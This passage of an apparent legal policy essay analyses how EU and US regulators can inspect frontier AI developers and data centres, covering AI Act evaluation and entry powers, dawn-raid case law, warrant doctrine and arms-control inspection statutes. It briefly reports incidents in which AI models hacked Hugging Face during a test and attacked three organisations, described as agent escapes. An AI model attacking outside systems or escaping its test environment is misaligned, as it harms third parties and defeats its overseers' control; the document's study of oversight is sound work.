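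The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to answer them well, and the evaluators would learn little about how the model answers other questions. But a company also uses its access logs to detect when somebody is copying its weights. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the final text keeps only "disable". The regulation does not oblige the Commission to keep its own log and show it to the provider later, so the provider might have no record with which to prove that evaluators went beyond the decision.

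The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It may pick them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or by ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before, and what contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests and commit to security protocols.

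A provider may object in writing to an expert on the grounds that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission, which chose the expert, may end the appointment if the objection proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", which is a demanding standard. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission decides.

The Commission does not need outside approval beforehand for any of this. A provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision, but under the EU treaties the decision stays in force while the case is pending. To have it suspended, the provider has to apply separately and show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. It also has to argue without seeing the Commission's evidence, because the regulation lets a provider see the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings,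 and by then the evaluation will usually be over. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply to the findings, a week more than in the draft.

### How the Commission has used these powers

As of December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, whereas Mondaq gives 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

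Events over the summer gave the AI Office a reason to go further. In July OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. The AI Office later asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

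Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could end in a fine, but the Commission can evaluate a model or act urgently without opening them. If it sees a risk of serious damage and initially finds that a provider has broken the Act, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

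The Commission is still preparing for technical work. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German outlet Heise, describes plans for secure test environments in which the Commission could examine advanced models itself. In November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a company for an extended period. The workshop's questions, listed in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, include how to define the scope of such an evaluation, expand it partway through, and resolve disputes about it. The July regulation allows employee-level access but does not specify how to expand the scope partway through or resolve disputes about it.

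### Whether officials may enter a data centre

The July regulation lists access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model among the technical ways of reaching the model, alongside APIs and source code, which suggests that the phrase does not give permission to visit a data centre. Neither the regulation nor Article 92 contains the provisions that normally accompany a power of entry in EU law, such as permission to seal rooms or a duty on the police to help. An implementing regulation also cannot create a power that the Act does not give. If a provider refused entry, the Commission could fine it but could not enter by force.

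A finished model may also be hosted on a different cluster from the one that trained it. Article 92 concerns a particular model, so it is poorly suited to finding out whether a data centre has run an undeclared job. It is also unclear whether the Commission could examine a training run in progress. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model's release, yet Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the planned proceedings may test where the exemption ends.

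The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the power of entry to the AI Act as Article 75a. This power applies to AI systems, meaning products built on a model, such as a chatbot app. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions including systems provided by law enforcement authorities. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

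For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that checks whether toys or machines meet safety rules. The general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, allows unannounced inspections and entry to any premises a business uses for its trade. For AI, Article 75a lets officials enter the operator's business premises, land or property in the Union, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared an earlier version of these powers with those in competition law, and the comparison still fits.

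Suppose a company makes a chatbot and runs it in its own data centre in Sweden. The AI Office could enter the data centre to check whether the chatbot complies with the Act. If the company were also training its next model there, officials would have much weaker grounds for examining the training cluster, because the inspection has to be for supervising a system and the new model is not yet part of one.

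If a cloud company owned the building, even the right to enter would be doubtful. The general law covers premises that a business uses, while Article 75a refers to the premises "of the operator concerned", and a recital bars the AI Office from using the general law to get around Article 75a. A court might well treat a rented hall as the operator's premises, but none has decided the question. The power also applies only within the EU, and most of the largest clusters are in the United States.

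Inspectors in a European office may be able to reach data stored abroad. In 2024, during an investigation into foreign subsidies, the Commission demanded the mailboxes of European employees of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Nuctech objected that the data were on servers in China, but the President of the General Court refused to suspend the demand. The ruling was only interim and concerned email, and a company would probably fight harder to protect its model weights.

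Article 75a also allows the AI Office to order an operator to retain data and documents. In a data centre, this may be more useful than sealing a room, because someone in another country can still delete a checkpoint stored inside. The rules on evaluating models contain no such power, although a developer can delete the records of a training run just as easily.

### What a national judge may check

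The wording of Article 75a comes largely from older laws. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's competition enforcement law, allows the Commission to carry out surprise inspections of companies, known as dawn raids. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives it a similar power. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *What to expect during dawn raids* (2024) noted the resemblance before the AI Act was final.

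| Power | Whom it covers | Entry | What the Commission must state | Judge beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | None | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines; technical means, components and conditions | No |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Operators of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Business premises in the EU | Subject matter, purpose, fines and right to court review | Where national law requires it |
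| Digital Services Act, Article 69 | Very large platforms and search engines, and other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach | Business premises | Subject matter, purpose, start date, penalties and right to court review | Where national law requires it |
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 20 | Companies and associations of companies | Business premises | Subject matter, purpose, start date, penalties and right to court review | Where national law requires it |
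| Regulation 1/2003, Article 21 | Anyone likely to be keeping business records relevant to a serious breach | Other premises, including the homes of managers and staff | The same, except penalties, with reasons for suspecting that the records are there | Always |

Under Article 69, officials may require the company to explain its IT systems and algorithms on the spot, a power that would suit AI inspections. They may also visit businesses other than the platform, which could include a company that hosts its data. Article 75a does not extend inspections to other businesses.

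The Commission orders all these inspections. A national judge is involved where national law requires a warrant, typically when the company refuses entry and the police have to help. The judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive for the subject matter of the inspection. Article 75a has almost the same test. To apply this test, the judge may ask for detailed explanations of why the Commission suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be, and how the company was involved. But the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the evidence in the Commission's file. Only the EU courts can decide whether the Commission's decision was lawful.

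This division of work goes back to *Hoechst* (1989). The Commission suspected Hoechst, a German chemical company, of taking part in a plastics cartel, but the company turned the Commission's inspectors away in January 1987. A Frankfurt court refused a search warrant because it saw no facts that justified suspicion. It granted one in late March, and the inspectors got in at the beginning of April. When Hoechst challenged the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must not replace the Commission's view of whether an inspection is needed with its own. Otherwise, the Commission might be able to inspect the same cartel in one country but not in another.

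The Court gave national judges a somewhat larger role in *Roquette Frères* (2002), which concerned an inspection of a French starch producer. The Commission must explain to the judge, in some detail, what infringement it suspects, what evidence it has and what it is looking for. A judge who finds the explanation not detailed enough must ask for more information before refusing authorisation. The legislators then wrote most of these requirements into Regulation 1/2003.

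In the Swedish example, a judge could ask why the AI Office suspected the chatbot's provider, and could refuse to let police shut down a machine hall over a minor gap in its paperwork. The judge probably could not refuse on the ground that the AI Office could have learned the same thing from a power meter reading, because that concerns whether the inspection was necessary. The provider would have to make that argument before the EU courts in Luxembourg.

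### How "subject matter and purpose" limits a search

Every inspection decision under Article 20 must specify its subject matter and purpose. In *Hoechst*, the Court called this a fundamental guarantee for the company, because it shows why the inspection is justified and how far the duty to cooperate extends. The Commission must state clearly which suspected facts it wants to investigate, but it does not have to reveal its evidence or give a full legal analysis.

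The Court also accepted that inspectors do not have to name each document in advance, because a right of entry would be of little use if they could ask only for papers they already knew about. A decision ordering an AI inspection can therefore define its scope by a suspicion, such as an undeclared training run in a given quarter, without listing the files that might prove it. Inspectors may then look for any files relevant to that suspicion.

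The EU courts can still annul part of an inspection decision if it is too broad. In 2009 the Commission ordered an inspection of Nexans, a French cable maker, that covered electric cables in general, although its evidence concerned only high-voltage underwater and underground cables. In *Nexans* (2012), the General Court annulled the decision for all other cables. The Commission could keep investigating the high-voltage cables, and in 2014 it fined Nexans and other producers for operating a cartel in them. If the AI Office had evidence about one model but ordered a search concerning all of a company's AI products, it would risk a similar partial annulment.

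A valid scope limits what inspectors may use more strictly than how much they may copy. In the same investigation, the Commission copied large amounts of computer data at Nexans and took them to Brussels to sort with the company's lawyers present. The Court of Justice allowed this in 2020. Sorting the data in Brussels spares a company from having inspectors in its offices for weeks. Copying model weights this way would be dangerous, because the Commission would have a copy of the model even if the weights turned out to be irrelevant to the investigation.

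In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission had inspected the German railway company over the price of electricity for trains. Before the inspection, it also told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, which the Commission used to order two further inspections. Inspectors may act on evidence they find by chance, but the Court of Justice held that these documents did not qualify because the Commission had briefed the inspectors on a suspicion outside the first inspection decision. The Court annulled both later decisions.

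This judgment is directly relevant to the gap between models and systems in the AI Act. The AI Office may use what it learns in an Article 75a inspection for any purpose of the Act, which appears to include enforcing the rules on models. It might therefore be tempted to use an inspection concerning a chatbot to search a data centre for evidence about training. The AI Office could probably pursue such evidence if inspectors came across it while checking the chatbot. But if the inspectors had been instructed to look for it, the company would have a strong argument that the stated purpose was a pretext.

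The Commission must also be able to show that it had good grounds when it ordered the inspection. In 2017 it inspected several French supermarket groups, including Intermarché, on suspicion of exchanging sensitive information. Much of its evidence came from interviews with suppliers, which it had not properly recorded. In the *Intermarché* judgments of 2023, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not rely on those interviews and annulled the inspection decisions entirely. An AI Office that acted on a whistleblower's phone call or an unusual power reading would need to record that evidence at the time, because a court may review it years later.

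In *Michelin* (2025), the General Court annulled part of a Commission inspection decision because the Commission had sufficient evidence for only part of the period under suspicion. The Commission had inspected the tyre maker in January 2024 over suspected price coordination, partly through public statements. The court's reasoning fits training runs well because they have a beginning and an end. Evidence that a cluster ran an undeclared job in March does not by itself justify reading two years of logs.

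### Whether review afterwards is enough

These judgments show that EU courts enforce the limits of an inspection, but slowly. Michelin waited about a year and a half for its judgment, Nexans almost four years, and the supermarkets six years for a final judgment. AI capabilities change so quickly that a court could easily rule on access to a model after the provider had retired it.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has applied it to business premises since 2002. In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), officials from the Czech competition authority had inspected a bakery company without a court's permission, and the authority fined the company for not cooperating fully. The Court held that effective review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a prior warrant, but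 that a court must then examine the facts that led to the inspection, whether it was necessary, and its length and scope. No Czech court had done so, and the Court found a violation.

The Commission can meet this standard. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the Court of Justice held that Commission inspections do not need a warrant in advance, because the EU courts can later review the facts and the law in full. How the standard applies to Article 92 is less clear, since officials might never enter a building. In *Bernh Larsen Holding* (2013), the human rights court treated a Norwegian tax authority's demand for a copy of a server shared by several companies as an interference with their rights. It found no violation, partly because the authority had to seal the copy and later destroy what it did not need. Demanding a copy of weights from a company's servers looks similar, and a court would probably want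 similar safeguards.

The case for letting the Commission authorise its own inspections rests on speed, expertise and consistency. A dawn raid depends on surprise, and a delay like the ten weeks or so that Hoechst gained in 1987 would give a company ample time to delete checkpoints or move a training run to another site. The AI Office also employs people who understand what access to a model's internal state involves, which few judges do. And if the courts of 27 member states each decided whether an inspection was necessary, companies with something to hide would be drawn to the countries whose courts were most reluctant to approve one.

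Under Article 92, however, the Commission already gives the provider notice. It consults the Board, may talk to the provider first, and sets a deadline for access. Five months after OpenAI disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face, the Commission was still reading replies to its questions, so waiting a few days for a judge's decision would hardly have slowed it down. The delay would matter more for an unannounced visit to a data centre. For AI systems, the AI Office can limit the effect of the delay by ordering the operator to retain its records while the judge decides.

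The need for expertise is a reason to give a judge technical help, but it does not make the Commission a neutral judge of its own requests. The Commission chooses the question, the experts and the depth of access, and may also impose the fine. It is also under political pressure. According to Bloomberg, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension. Approval from an independent court would make that accusation harder to sustain.

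Court review after the Commission has gained access also protects some secrets much better than others. If a court annuls a search for documents, the Commission can return them and leave them out of its case, which undoes most of the harm. The Commission cannot reverse a leak of model weights, however, and if the provider had to switch off its logs, a court may struggle to establish what evaluators did. The present rules are therefore reasonable for requests for information and tests through an API, which reveal relatively little. The argument for requiring a court's approval first is strongest for access to weights and employee-level access.

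Under EU competition law, the Commission can already order an inspection of a company's offices on its own authority, but Article 21 requires a judge's permission to search a manager's home, because the intrusion is greater. The judge considers how serious the suspected breach is, how important the evidence would be, and how likely it is to be there. A judge could consider the same factors when the Commission wants a model's weights, which it can currently request without anyone's permission.

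## When American inspectors need a warrant

In the United States, officials who want to inspect a business against its owner's wishes normally need a warrant from a judge. The rule comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and lets judges issue warrants only on "probable cause". In a criminal case, the police meet that standard by giving the judge good reason to think that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. Regulators on a routine visit usually have no such reason, because they are there to find out whether anything is wrong. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has worked out what regulators must show instead, and which businesses they may enter without a warrant. The closest American models for an AI inspection law are two statutes in which Congress applied these rules to international arms inspectors.

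### What an inspector has to show a judge

In June 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about inspections without a warrant. San Francisco had prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and Seattle had convicted Norman See for refusing to let the fire department into his locked warehouse. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the Court held that, with narrow exceptions, searching private property without consent or a warrant is unreasonable, even if the inspectors only want to check compliance with a housing or fire code. *See v. Seattle* applied the same principles to business premises.

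The Court also made these warrants easier to get, because a city could never inspect a whole neighbourhood if it needed evidence of faulty wiring in each building. *Camara* created the administrative warrant, which a judge can issue based on reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as their age, their type and the time since the last inspection.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) explains more fully what inspectors must show to get a warrant. In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector called at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, but the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away because he had none. The Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three.

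Under *Barlow's*, a regulator can get an administrative warrant by offering specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in each industry and how often the agency wants to visit. If it relies on a plan, it must also explain how the plan led to that business. In its application to inspect Barlow's company, the agency said only that the inspection was part of a programme, and did not describe the programme or explain why the company fell within it.

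Suppose Congress created an AI inspectorate that published a plan to count the chips once a year at every site with more than 10,000 of them, in an order drawn by lot. The inspectorate could probably get a warrant by giving the judge the plan, the site's declared chip count and the result of the draw, even if nobody suspected the operator of anything. A statement that the site was "important for AI safety" would not be enough to get one.

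An alarm from a power meter is harder to classify. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the detector caught 87% of hidden training runs and raised false alarms on 0.1% of readings without one. If sites that claim to do no training produced a million daily readings, and one in 1,000 contained a hidden run, the detector would catch 870 hidden runs and raise 999 false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 47% of the time. If only one reading in 10,000 contained a hidden run, an alarm would be right about 8% of the time. Courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, but an 8% chance is a weak basis for accusing anyone of a crime. The inspectorate could avoid the problem by including the alarm in its plan as one of the neutral criteria. The judge would then only have to check that the threshold was reasonable and that the readings had crossed it.

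The Court thought a warrant was useful because a neutral official confirms that the inspection is lawful and follows the plan, and the owner learns its limits at the door. The Court was especially concerned about documents. The order the government had obtained against Barlow covered records, files and papers bearing on whether his workplace was safe, and the Court rejected the claim that inspectors could look through documents so broadly without a warrant. The AI equivalent, "all files bearing on the safety of the model", would include the weights.

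The government objected that an owner who turned an inspector away would have time to hide violations. The Court replied that most owners consent, and that an inspector can get a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without the owner's knowledge, and return unannounced. The Court's answer is weaker for a data centre, where an engineer can delete a checkpoint in minutes. Inspectors who expect a refusal would do better to get the warrant before their first visit.

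### Businesses that inspectors may enter without a warrant

In the early 1970s the Court had allowed warrantless inspections of liquor sellers and gun dealers, reasoning that anyone who enters such a closely regulated trade knows that the government will be watching. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court upheld a law allowing such inspections of mines, after the president of a stone quarry had refused to let a federal inspector continue without a warrant. Mining was among the most dangerous industries in the country, and the statute set a regular timetable, including at least four visits a year to underground mines. If an owner refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in, and the government had to ask a court for an injunction.

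*New York v. Burger* (1987) extended the exception to vehicle junkyards. Police officers had asked to see the licence and stock records of a junkyard in Brooklyn. The owner had neither, so the officers checked the serial numbers of the vehicles and parts in the yard and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the search, and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated industry:

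1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law must make inspections certain and regular enough to provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. The owner has to know that inspectors will come, and the law has to limit their discretion over when they come and what they examine.

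The exception has looked narrower since the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted five to four to strike down the on-demand requirement because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Court calls this precompliance review.

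Under this rule, most inspections would never reach a judge, because review is required only if the business objects. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records that is often a simple form and requires no probable cause. The business can then ask a judge or an administrative law judge to cancel it. An officer who reasonably suspects that the business will alter the records may guard them until the hearing. The officer can also still seek an *ex parte* warrant, which a judge issues without hearing from the business.

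Los Angeles argued that this rule did not apply because hotels were a closely regulated industry. The majority answered that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years, and that hotels, unlike those four, were not inherently dangerous. The ordinance would have failed *Burger*'s conditions anyway, partly because it did not limit which hotels the police could search or how often.

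When the decision came out, Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting the older exception. Justice Scalia pointed out in his dissent that lower courts had already applied the exception to pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. Three of the five justices in the majority, Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, have since left the Court, so the narrow reading may not last.

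### Whether frontier AI could count as closely regulated

The best precedent for including frontier AI is a remark in *Dewey*. The Court said it would be absurd to require a long history of regulation, because a new and very dangerous industry could then never qualify, and it gave nuclear power as an example. AI developers have themselves warned that their models could help people build biological weapons, and last July's attack on Hugging Face showed that an internal test can harm another company. Scalia would ask what people expect when they enter a business. Someone who started a frontier AI company after Congress had introduced licences, compulsory declarations of clusters and regular inspections would find it hard to claim that an inspection was unexpected.

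Congress has introduced none of these. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and most of the laws that bind AI developers also bind other companies. An inspection statute alone could not easily create the missing history of regulation. In *Patel*, the majority said the city was wise not to argue that the challenged ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated.

A federally licensed developer of frontier models would have a fair chance of falling within the exception for closely regulated businesses, but I would not expect a general cloud company to. A cloud company is much like a hotel in that it rents space to strangers, most of whom are harmless, and keeps a register of who used what and when. If a few dangerous customers made the whole business closely regulated, inspectors would not need a warrant to enter a data centre that mostly serves hospitals and film studios.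 The U.S. Supreme Court resisted that kind of expansion in *Patel*, where it worried that a narrow exception would swallow the rule.

Even for a licensed developer, the government would have to show that getting a warrant would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The developer could answer that a judge can order it to preserve its records while she considers the request. Scalia thought it odd to protect a motel's register from a quick look by letting the police seize it. If guarding a cluster meant switching it off, stopping 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. But a preservation order does not require this, since the developer can save its logs and checkpoints while the training continues. However, an inspector outside the building cannot watch over those files as a police officer can watch over a motel's register, and has to trust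 the developer not to delete them.

The statute would also need to set a timetable and limits for inspections. A law that let officials inspect "any AI facility at any time" would probably fail *Burger*'s third condition. A law that authorised four visits a year to every cluster above a stated size, and limited those visits to checking serial numbers and meter readings, would be much more likely to meet it.

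### Observing a data centre from outside

An inspector needs no warrant to see what any member of the public can see, as the Court noted in *Barlow's*. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the company had refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second inspection of its Michigan plant. The agency then hired a commercial photographer, without seeking a warrant, to fly over the site with a precision mapping camera, at one point as low as 1,200 feet. The Court held by five votes to four that taking the photographs was not a search.

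Under *Dow* (1986), an AI inspectorate could photograph a data centre from the air without a warrant and count its cooling units, transformers and new buildings. The Court suggested that using satellite technology unavailable to the public might require a warrant, but this is less of an obstacle now that anyone can buy detailed satellite images.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected that a man in Oregon was growing marijuana at home under hot lamps. They pointed a thermal camera at his house, found that part of it was unusually warm, and used this to get a warrant. Their suspicion was correct, but the Court held that the scan was a search because the agents had used a device not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home.

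Whether *Kyllo* protects a data centre is uncertain. The majority relied heavily on the special privacy of the home, and distinguished *Dow* partly because that case concerned an industrial site. Thermal cameras have also become cheap since 2001, so a court might decide they are now in general public use. Inspectors can therefore probably measure the heat leaving a cooling tower without a warrant, but they would learn little about the workload beyond the fact that the site was busy. Cooling systems release heat slowly, which would smooth out the once-a-second rhythm of a training run.

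More revealing methods carry more legal risk. In *Dow*, the Court warned that a device able to pick up conversations about trade secrets through a wall would raise much more serious questions. An antenna that identified the workload from the chips' signals might fall under that warning. Attaching a sensor to an operator's cables would require consent or a warrant, because it involves touching the operator's property. Readings from the electricity company's own meter are easier to obtain, but perhaps not without limits. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility conducted a search, though a reasonable one, when it collected homes' electricity readings every 15 minutes. A business has less privacy than a home, but Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs two readings a second, which reveal far more than one every 15 minutes.

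### The statute for chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges its members to admit international inspectors, both for routine visits to declared sites and for challenge inspections requested by another member. When the Senate agreed to ratification in April 1997, it attached 28 conditions. The last, on the Fourth Amendment, required the President to certify that the government would obtain a warrant whenever a site withheld consent. In his certification, which Congress printed, the President promised an administrative warrant for routine inspections and a criminal warrant for challenge inspections.

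The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, sets out how the government gets access to a site for a routine inspection. When the treaty's inspectorate announces an inspection, the government must send the site written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the dates, and the inspectors' names and titles. The government must then ask for consent, which the site may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the site refuses, the government can apply to a judge for a warrant. The judge hears the application *ex parte* (without the site taking part) unless the government asks otherwise. Once the judge has issued a warrant, wilfully obstructing the inspection is unlawful.

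For a routine inspection, the government's affidavit (a sworn written statement) must show:

- that the convention is in force for the United States;
- that the site has to report data under the Act and is open to routine inspection;
- that the inspection has one of the purposes listed in the Act, which for most plants means checking that their activities match their declarations;
- which items, documents and areas the inspectors will search or seize;
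- for all but the most dangerous class of chemicals, that the site has not had more than one routine inspection that year, and, for the least dangerous classes, that the national total will not exceed 20;
- that the inspectorate chose the site by the convention's procedures, which for the least dangerous classes means a weighted random draw;
- the earliest start and the latest finish;
- that the inspection will not exceed the convention's time limits, unless the site agrees.

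If the affidavit covers all of this, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. The warrant has to specify the same matters and, if known, who will take part. This leaves the judge little discretion. She can check that the government followed the rules, but the Act does not require her to consider whether a less intrusive inspection would do. That works well enough for chemical plants, because the convention contains detailed limits. An AI statute without such limits would need to give the judge more discretion.

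A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, and any other evidence that someone has violated the Act. It must also identify the inspectors and describe the areas they will inspect, the records they will review and the samples they will take. The warrant must specify which documents, data, equipment and computers the inspectors may examine or seize.

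To issue a warrant, a judge needs evidence of a violation of American law, not only of a treaty. Suppose a future AI treaty banned training runs above a certain size, but Congress never made such runs illegal. Even if another country presented excellent evidence that an American company had carried out a banned run, the government would have no crime on which to base a warrant. An implementing statute would need to prohibit whatever the treaty's challenge inspections are meant to uncover.

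Several of the Act's protections would suit AI, but the exclusion for research data would need rewriting. Under the U.S. Code, inspections do not extend to research data unless the convention requires it. In a chemical plant, this protects recipes for products still under development while inspectors examine the equipment and stocks. In an AI laboratory, nearly every record of a training run is research data, so the same exclusion could leave inspectors with little to examine beyond the chips. A better version would protect specific information, such as the training method and customers' data, and allow inspectors to learn the amount of compute.

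The Act also requires an FBI agent to accompany almost every inspection and bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from taking part. This reassures companies that treaty inspectors will not bring in officials looking for pollution or safety violations. Samples may not go to a laboratory abroad for analysis, and such a rule would be even more valuable for model weights. If an inspector leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a financial loss, the Senate's conditions require the President to hold back half of the country's regular contribution to the treaty body until the leaker has lost immunity from lawsuits or the company is satisfied.

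The President may also refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. Applied to AI, this power could exempt the most important sites from all inspection, since governments tend to regard their leading clusters as national assets.

### The statute for nuclear inspections

Congress used a simpler procedure in 2006 for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear activities. The statute's opening findings, in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, state that the United States takes part voluntarily, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and exclude locations, information and activities of direct national security significance.

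| | Chemical, routine | Chemical, challenge | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the site refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Grounds for choosing the site | The convention's selection procedures | Probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act | Specific evidence of a false or incomplete report, or a neutral plan |
| Entry without consent or a warrant | No | No | Where the protocol gives two hours' notice or less, if the Fourth Amendment allows |
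| National security | President may refuse | President may refuse | Excluded from the start |

The affidavit in the nuclear statute also has eight items. Under the U.S. Code, the government must state that the protocol is in force and covers the location, that the purpose of the access and the request for it both fit the protocol's access rules, and that the IAEA will stay within the protocol's limits on what it may do and collect. It must also list the items, documents and areas concerned, and give the start, expected duration and times of day. Finally, it must state that it chose the location in one of the two ways the Court accepted in *Barlow's*.

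The nuclear statute is the better starting point for AI, because an administrative warrant is available even when there is suspicion. The evidence need only concern a mistake in a report, and it is much easier to show that a site that declared 50,000 chips appears to have 80,000 than to establish a crime. The exception for very short notice would be harder to copy, because it applies mainly when IAEA inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, and the federal government has regulated nuclear plants closely for decades. A court would be less likely to accept a visit to a data centre at two hours' notice without consent or a warrant.

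The civil penalty would also need updating. Anyone who obstructs access can be fined up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That adds up to about $9 million a year, which a frontier developer could pay without much trouble.

### Whose consent counts when three firms share a data centre

One company may run a data centre's building while a cloud company leases a locked hall inside it and owns the chips there, and an AI developer rents those chips to train a model. An inspector seeking consent to an inspection then has to decide which company to ask.

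To decide who can consent to a search, American courts look at who uses and controls a place, rather than who owns it. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not let the police into a tenant's house. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), it held that a hotel clerk could not let them into a guest's room. The building company may have a key to the hall for use in a fire, but it cannot admit inspectors on the cloud company's behalf. Under *United States v. Matlock* (1974), however, a person who shares a place with others can consent to its search if they have joint access or control for most purposes.

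| Firm | Can consent to | Cannot consent to |
|---|---|---|
| Building company | Entry to the grounds and its own plant rooms; readings from its own meters; its visitor logs | Entry to the leased hall |
| Cloud company | Entry to the hall; counting and examining its chips; checks on how it has connected them | Reading the developer's weights, code and training data |
| AI developer | Access to its model, training records and test results; access to its own offices | Entry to the hall; access to other customers' data |

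The cloud company's job records are its own business records, and customers usually have little constitutional protection for records that another company keeps about them. But the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that sell computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the government records about a customer. The inspectors would therefore need either the developer's consent or legal process, which is a subpoena for some records and a court order for others.

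Consent covers only what a reasonable person would take it to cover. If the cloud company agrees to a chip count, the inspectors may read serial numbers but may not plug a device into a server. Similarly, the developer could let inspectors rerun part of its training on a sealed machine without letting them copy a checkpoint. Either company can withdraw its consent, and the inspectors would then need a warrant to continue.

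The three firms may also disagree. Suppose the cloud company admits inspectors because it wants to keep its government contracts, but the developer objects. The inspectors can count the chips, since those belong to the cloud company and sit in its hall. They should not rely on the cloud company's permission to open the developer's files, particularly if the files are encrypted and only the developer has the key. They need the developer's agreement or a warrant that names the files. If several customers share the hall, the warrant should also identify the machines the developer uses, so that the inspectors do not read other customers' data.

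The arms control statutes fit this arrangement poorly. Under the chemical weapons Act, notice goes to the owner and to the "operator, occupant, or agent in charge of the premises", and the government must seek consent from one of them. In this data centre, the building company and the cloud company fit the description, but the developer may not, because it rents computing time and might never have sent anyone to the building. The company with the most valuable secrets could therefore be the only one of the three with no right to notice. An AI statute could fix this by requiring notice to any customer whose model or records the inspectors want to examine, and that customer's consent for any access to them without a warrant. If advance notice would give the developer time to delete evidence, the judge could first order the cloud company to preserve the files.

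## Private verifiers licensed by the state

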